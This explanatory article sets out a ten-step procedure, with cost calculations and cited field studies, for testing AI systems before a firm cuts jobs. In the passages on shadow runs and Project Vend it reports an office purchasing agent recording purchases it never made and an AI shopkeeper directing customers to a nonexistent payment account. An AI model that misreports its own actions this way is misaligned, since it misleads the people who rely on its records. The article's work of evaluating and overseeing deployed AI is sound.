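Before it cuts any jobs, a firm can learn most of what it needs to know. A sound procedure has ten steps, most of which companies or researchers already use. The costs here are invented for the hypothetical insurer with 40 claims handlers.

| Step | Error it prevents | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the role's work from logs and from staff | Testing only the visible part of the job | 40 hours |
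| 2. Draw a random sample of past cases, with extra rare and costly ones | Testing on easy cases | 10 hours |
| 3. Fix the standard in advance | Moving the pass mark after seeing the results | 15 hours |
| 4. Have judges compare AI and staff output blind | Marking by style, or by opinion of AI | 67 hours |
| 5. Repeat some of the tasks | Mistaking luck for ability | 10 hours |
| 6. Do a shadow run | Missing faults that appear only in live work | 50 hours and a month's delay |
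| 7. Roll out in stages with a comparison group | Crediting the AI with changes it didn't cause | Several months in which only some staff benefit |
| 8. Set stop rules | Letting a failing system run on | Some false alarms |
| 9. Cut posts only after a full business cycle | Staffing for the quiet season | Wages for surplus posts |
| 10. Test again when the model changes | Relying on an old result | 33 hours per model |

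The first six steps take about 190 hours, which costs less than $8,000 at $40 an hour. If the AI could do the work of seven posts costing $60,000 a year each, the decision would be worth $420,000 a year.

### What a case costs

The tests have to supply the numbers for a simple comparison:

AI cost per case = running cost + checking cost + (share of cases with a caught error × cost of rework) + (share with a missed error × harm)

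Suppose the AI costs $0.50 per case to run, and checking its output costs $1 in staff time. The check catches an error in 8% of cases, and each of these errors costs $8 to fix. In another 2% of cases, the check misses an error. An employee working without AI costs $6 per case and makes an unnoticed error in 1% of cases.

Excluding the harm from missed errors, a case costs $2.14 with AI and $6 with an employee. The AI misses one more error per 100 cases than the employee does, so it is cheaper overall if a missed error costs less than about $386.

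| Harm from one missed error | AI with a check, per case | Employee, per case |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.54 | $6.20 |
| $100 | $4.14 | $7.00 |
| $386 | $9.86 | $9.86 |
| $1,000 | $22.14 | $16.00 |

A firm should do this calculation separately for each kind of case. An unclear email about a deductible might cost the insurer $20 to put right, while wrongly refusing a claim for a house fire could cost it many thousands. Checking isn't always worthwhile. Without the check, the AI would cost $0.50 a case and 10% of cases would contain errors, which is cheaper than checking if an error costs less than about $20.

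Some evidence supports setting the cost of rework ($8) above the cost of having an employee do the case from scratch ($6). *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Staff supervised an AI agent that answered standardized customer chats, and took over when it had difficulty. When monitoring software called in a person because the request was beyond the AI, the chat lasted 19% longer than a similar chat that a person had handled throughout. The difference was 41% when the software called in a person because the customer was frustrated. These figures measure the length of the chat, not the employee's working time, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

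In that trial, the AI finished 35% of its chats alone, in about a third of the usual time. Across all the chats suitable for AI, including those where people had to step in, the time saved was only 17%. A firm that counted only the chats the AI finished alone would have greatly overestimated the time saved.

The share of missed errors is the hardest number to measure because nobody noticed them the first time, so somebody has to recheck a random sample of the accepted work more thoroughly. If a recheck of 500 cases finds ten missed errors, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3.7%. The AI is cheaper at 1% whatever an error costs, but at 3.7% it is cheaper only if an error costs less than about $140.

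### Testing on past cases

Logs cover only the work that a computer system recorded. To learn about the rest, the insurer could ask several handlers to list, for a week, the things they do that leave no record, such as calming an angry customer or asking a colleague about an old claim. Handlers have little reason to be candid if they expect to lose their jobs because of the list, so it would help to promise that nobody will be dismissed during the trial.

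A purely random sample will contain too few of the cases that matter most. Suppose 2% of the insurer's cases are injury claims. A random sample of 300 would include only about six, so the insurer draws 300 ordinary cases and 100 injury claims. The AI gets 95% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the injury claims right. Its success rate across all 400 is 86%, which underestimates its success rate on the insurer's actual work because injury claims make up 25% of the sample but only 2% of the work. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives 94%.

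Even 94% is a poor summary, because some mistakes cost far more than others. If a mistake costs $20 on an ordinary case and $5,000 on an injury claim, injury claims account for about 98% of the expected harm. The insurer should probably have people keep handling injury claims and consider AI for the rest.

A firm has to set the standard before anyone sees the AI's output. Otherwise, managers can excuse mistakes or add requirements to get the result they want. Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record for benchmarks that a firm could borrow. It states what work the test represents and under what conditions, what the next person needs from that work, and which of those needs the score checks. Comparing the last two entries shows what the test misses. In the case of the uploaded user file with scrambled addresses, adding one check caught three faulty scripts that had passed all six original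 tests.

The pass mark should depend on how well staff do the same cases. Requiring 98% makes little sense if experienced handlers achieve 93%.

Judges then see the AI's reply and the employee's in random order and in the same format. The employee's replies should come from ordinary working days, because people write more carefully when they know their work will be compared. Judges may still recognize the AI's style, so the firm should ask them to guess which reply is which. If they usually guess correctly, the firm should rely more on facts anyone can verify, such as whether the deductible was right.

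For the fifth step, the insurer runs 50 of the cases four more times to see whether the AI fails on the same ones each time. These extra runs don't count as new cases.

### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the AI handles real incoming work alongside staff, and the firm scores the AI's output without using it. If the AI can use tools, the firm has to block actions with outside effects, such as sending a payment, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends. Staff shouldn't see the AI's answers, because the firm needs to compare the AI with unaided staff.

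*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives a rough idea of what shadow running can add to isolated testing. In its tests of software upgrades for robot-type agents, isolated testing found 60% of the detected faults and shadow running found the other 40%. One type of fault, in which an agent retried failed actions erratically, appeared only under live timing.

Office work has similar problems when many requests arrive at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a purchasing agent that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break. It refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter. But with dozens of requests open, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A test that gave it one order at a time would have missed this, so the shadow run should use the firm's real volume of work as well as real cases.

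A shadow run works best for tasks with a single response. In a longer exchange, a handler might ask a customer for a photograph when the AI would have asked for a receipt. The customer's answer then fits only the handler's question, so the AI's version of the conversation can't continue. A shadow run also can't show how customers would react to the AI. On Taobao, customers whose chats the AI finished alone came back with the same problem no more often than usual, but they rated the service almost a full point lower out of five.

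### A rollout with a comparison group

The next step is to give the AI some of the real work. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes giving each new version 1% to 5% of the traffic first. This limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the firm also needs a group doing similar work without AI over the same period for comparison.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied how a large American software company introduced an AI tool for its support staff. The staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by chat, and the tool suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. In August 2020 the company ran a pilot with about 50 people and gave the tool to a randomly chosen half. It then extended access as fast as two trainers could teach people to use the tool. The average share of a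 team with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January. Managers sent members of the same team to different training sessions to avoid disrupting service, so for months people with and without the tool did the same job on the same teams.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that AI increased the number of chats staff resolved per hour by 15%, after allowing for differences between individuals, their growing experience, and events that affected everyone, such as tax season. Staff with AI resolved 2.5 chats an hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, so a manager who compared only these figures would have credited AI with a 47% gain. That would have been too high, because the staff who got AI were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had it.

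Even this average is a poor guide to staffing. The least skilled and experienced workers resolved 30% more issues an hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. Cutting the expensive experts could still be a mistake, because the tool had learned partly from the best workers' chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that it may handle new problems less well if those people contribute less. The study also measured how the tool helped staff, not whether it could replace them. Resolving 15% more chats an hour means the same number of chats takes about 13% fewer hours.

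Managers chose who got the tool first, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one, although several statistical checks gave similar results. A firm that can use a lottery to decide who gets the tool first should do so.

A comparison group can also reveal that an informal check wrongly failed an AI. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to interviews with a person or an AI voice agent, and people made every hiring decision. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, so the company would have rejected it if it had relied on a poll of them. But 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI received offers, compared with 8.70% of the others. Those assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay at least a month. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026)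 add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so the retention figures are stronger evidence than the recruiters' scores. The AI also had drawbacks that a count of offers leaves out. Technical problems affected 7% of its interviews, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

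The comparison should cover all the work, including the part that people still do. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used AI callers for the first days after a missed payment and people afterward. When the lender improved its AI in 2021, the AI collected 3 percentage points more of the debt by day five. But the borrowers left to the human callers were then harder to persuade, so those callers collected 3 points less on day six and the total hardly changed.

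On Taobao, ratings fell by 0.4 points for the chats suitable for AI but rose slightly for the others, because staff had more attention to give them. Overall, ratings didn't change significantly, partly because only about 6% of chats were suitable for AI. A firm can measure both effects if it assigns whole employees or teams to work either with or without AI. If it assigned individual chats instead, each employee would handle some with AI and some without, and the comparison would miss the benefit to chats unsuitable for AI.

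### When to stop and when to cut posts

A stop rule states in advance what result will make the firm pause the rollout. Without one, managers tend to argue about each bad week after it happens. Suppose the insurer expects missed errors in 2% of cases, thoroughly rechecks 200 cases a week, and pauses if it finds nine or more. If the rate jumps to 6%, the insurer has about an 85% chance of catching the increase in the first week. If the rate stays at 2%, there is still a roughly one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks, so a pause should lead to an investigation rather than end the project.

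The firm also needs a rule for when to give up on an AI that isn't good enough, with a date for trying again. Shopify's hiring rule set no point for giving up.

The firm should cut posts last, after it has used the AI through its busiest season. The insurer might find seven handlers surplus in June but need all of them after the winter storms. Commonwealth Bank confirmed its cuts less than two months after introducing its AI, and calls then rose.

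Waiting costs less in wages than it first appears, because normal departures under a hiring freeze would remove six of the insurer's seven surplus posts within a year. The insurer would pay for an average of four surplus posts over that year, or about $240,000. If a mistaken cut would cost $1 million in overtime, rehiring and lost customers, and waiting would reveal the mistake, the year-long wait is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 24%. A three-month wait costs about $94,000 and is worthwhile above 9%. An insurer with thorough test results and a steady workload could reasonably choose the shorter wait, but one that has seen only a demo should wait the full year.

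Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of call center staff leave each year. At that rate, a team of 40 would lose seven people in under four months, so the firm would have little reason to dismiss anyone because of AI.

Layoffs may also make the AI less useful. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews and found that staff became much more negative about AI after their companies announced AI-related layoffs. Companies whose staff were more negative about AI were also less productive. This correlation may exist only because struggling firms have unhappier staff, but people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to help a firm find out what its AI does well.

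### A whole job on a small scale

Some jobs are small enough to test in full. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the fridge.

Claudius could do many of the separate tasks, such as quickly finding suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discounts, then brought them back within days. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". A test of separate tasks might have caught the bad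 prices, but it couldn't have shown that the AI would reverse its own decision days later.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. A second AI acting as its chief executive was much less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the same model ran both. A firm that uses one AI to check another should therefore measure how many errors both miss.

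In June 2026, Lichtenberg quoted Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs as saying of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Nobody had run a matching shop with a human manager, so this is an impression, and it comes from someone whose company builds such systems. Doing well at vending also doesn't guarantee doing well at similar jobs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the AI running Andon Labs' café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

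Project Vend tested a whole job with real customers and very little money at risk. But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions in the same phase, so it can't say exactly how much each contributed. The customers were also unusual, since many tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun.

### Published protocols

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most exact published procedures for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use. The firm defines success in advance and divides its past cases into two sets. It uses the first set to find the cheapest rule for deciding which of the AI's answers a person must review, then tests that rule, unchanged, on the second set. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the firm's target, so an average just above the target isn't enough. If the firm adjusts the rule afterward,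 it needs new cases to test it.

The overall success rate is the share of answers accepted without review times their success rate, plus the share reviewed times the reviewers' success rate. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person reviews 30% of its answers, and reviewers are right 95% of the time. If the firm picks answers for review at random, 84.5% of the final results will be right. If it instead reviews the answers with the lowest stated confidence, and that confidence is a good enough guide that 92% of the accepted answers are right, the total is about 93%.

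Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from a clinical audit, with questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Qualifying at a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher score would have to pay for 960 more reviews per 10,000 audits.

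The clinical study assumed how well reviewers would do instead of measuring it, which is a weakness because reviewers get the hardest cases. On Taobao, staff who took over from the AI when customers were already frustrated sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Chatrath and colleagues partly address this by calculating how good reviewers have to be for the system to qualify. A firm can then check whether its own reviewers are that good.

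*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) covers the later steps better. It is about software that decides how an AI system should handle each request, and it recommends four stages: replaying past cases, a shadow run, live use on low-risk tasks with strict cost limits, and a randomized or staggered comparison where possible. It also advises setting the criteria before testing and reporting results separately for each kind of work. The checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that the firm should record every step the agent takes, decide which actions need prior approval, and have a way to go back to the old system.

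A firm could sensibly use the first protocol for past cases and the second for going live. These protocols help it decide whether to use an AI system, but to make decisions about jobs, it also needs to know how well its current staff do the same work and how much work to expect.

### Fast models, impatient rivals and small firms

Models change every few months, but the insurer can reuse most of its work to test a new one. The list of tasks, the sample, the standard and the scores for staff all stay useful, so each new test means judging 400 new replies, which takes about 33 hours. A firm can also read its own results within days, while published research can be out of date by the time it appears. The Taobao trial took 17 days in August 2024, and the paper is dated May 2026. The insurer should also keep some cases that its team never uses to adjust the AI's instructions.

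The firm can't restart the slower steps with every model release. If a new model passes the tests on the past cases and in a short shadow run, the firm can add it to the existing rollout as an upgrade. What the firm has learned about its busy season still applies with any model.

The objection that rivals won't wait is stronger. If a missed error costs $50, the AI in the cost comparison saves $3.36 a case, so a firm with 100,000 cases a year loses $84,000 by waiting three months. When the saving is that clear and errors do little harm, the test should be short. But the procedure mostly delays dismissals, not the use of AI. Alibaba, for example, gave its agent to all its customer service workers the day after the trial ended.

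Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business, and warns them about competitors with almost no employees. He roughly guessed that AI was zero years from being able to replace a whole vending business, about two years for a retailer like Walmart and about five for a health care company. Even if he is right, most firms have time for a trial of a few months.

Small firms can't spare 190 hours, but they also have less at stake. A firm with three office staff might be deciding about half a post, worth $30,000 a year. Judging two versions of 60 random past cases, at five minutes per version, would take ten hours and cost about $400.

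### A shorter version for decisions that are easy to reverse

The amount of testing should depend mainly on how easily the firm can undo the decision.

| Decision | How easily the firm can reverse it | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff use AI drafts | At once | Try it and spot-check the results |
| Leave a vacancy open for three months | Within a few months | 60 random past cases, a written standard, blind judging and a date to reconsider |
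| Let AI answer customers directly | At once, but some harm may last | The same, plus repeated runs, a shadow run, a 1% to 5% start and a stop rule |
| Cut posts | Slowly and expensively | All ten steps |

If an error could injure someone or cost them their home, the firm should go beyond the suggestions in the table, even if it could easily switch the AI off. But a firm can try a cheap internal tool without any of these steps and drop it the next day if it doesn't work well.

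Turning off the AI doesn't always undo its effects. The Chinese lender also ran an experiment in which AI called some borrowers for the first five days and people called the rest. By day five, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of what they owed. People then took over, and by day 30 the gap was only 0.8 points, but it hardly narrowed over the next 11 months. In each of the following 12 months, the AI group was 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late. The AI callers dated from around 2021 and were much less capable than today's, so the size of the effect may be out of date. But a trial that ended after a month would have missed most of those late payments.
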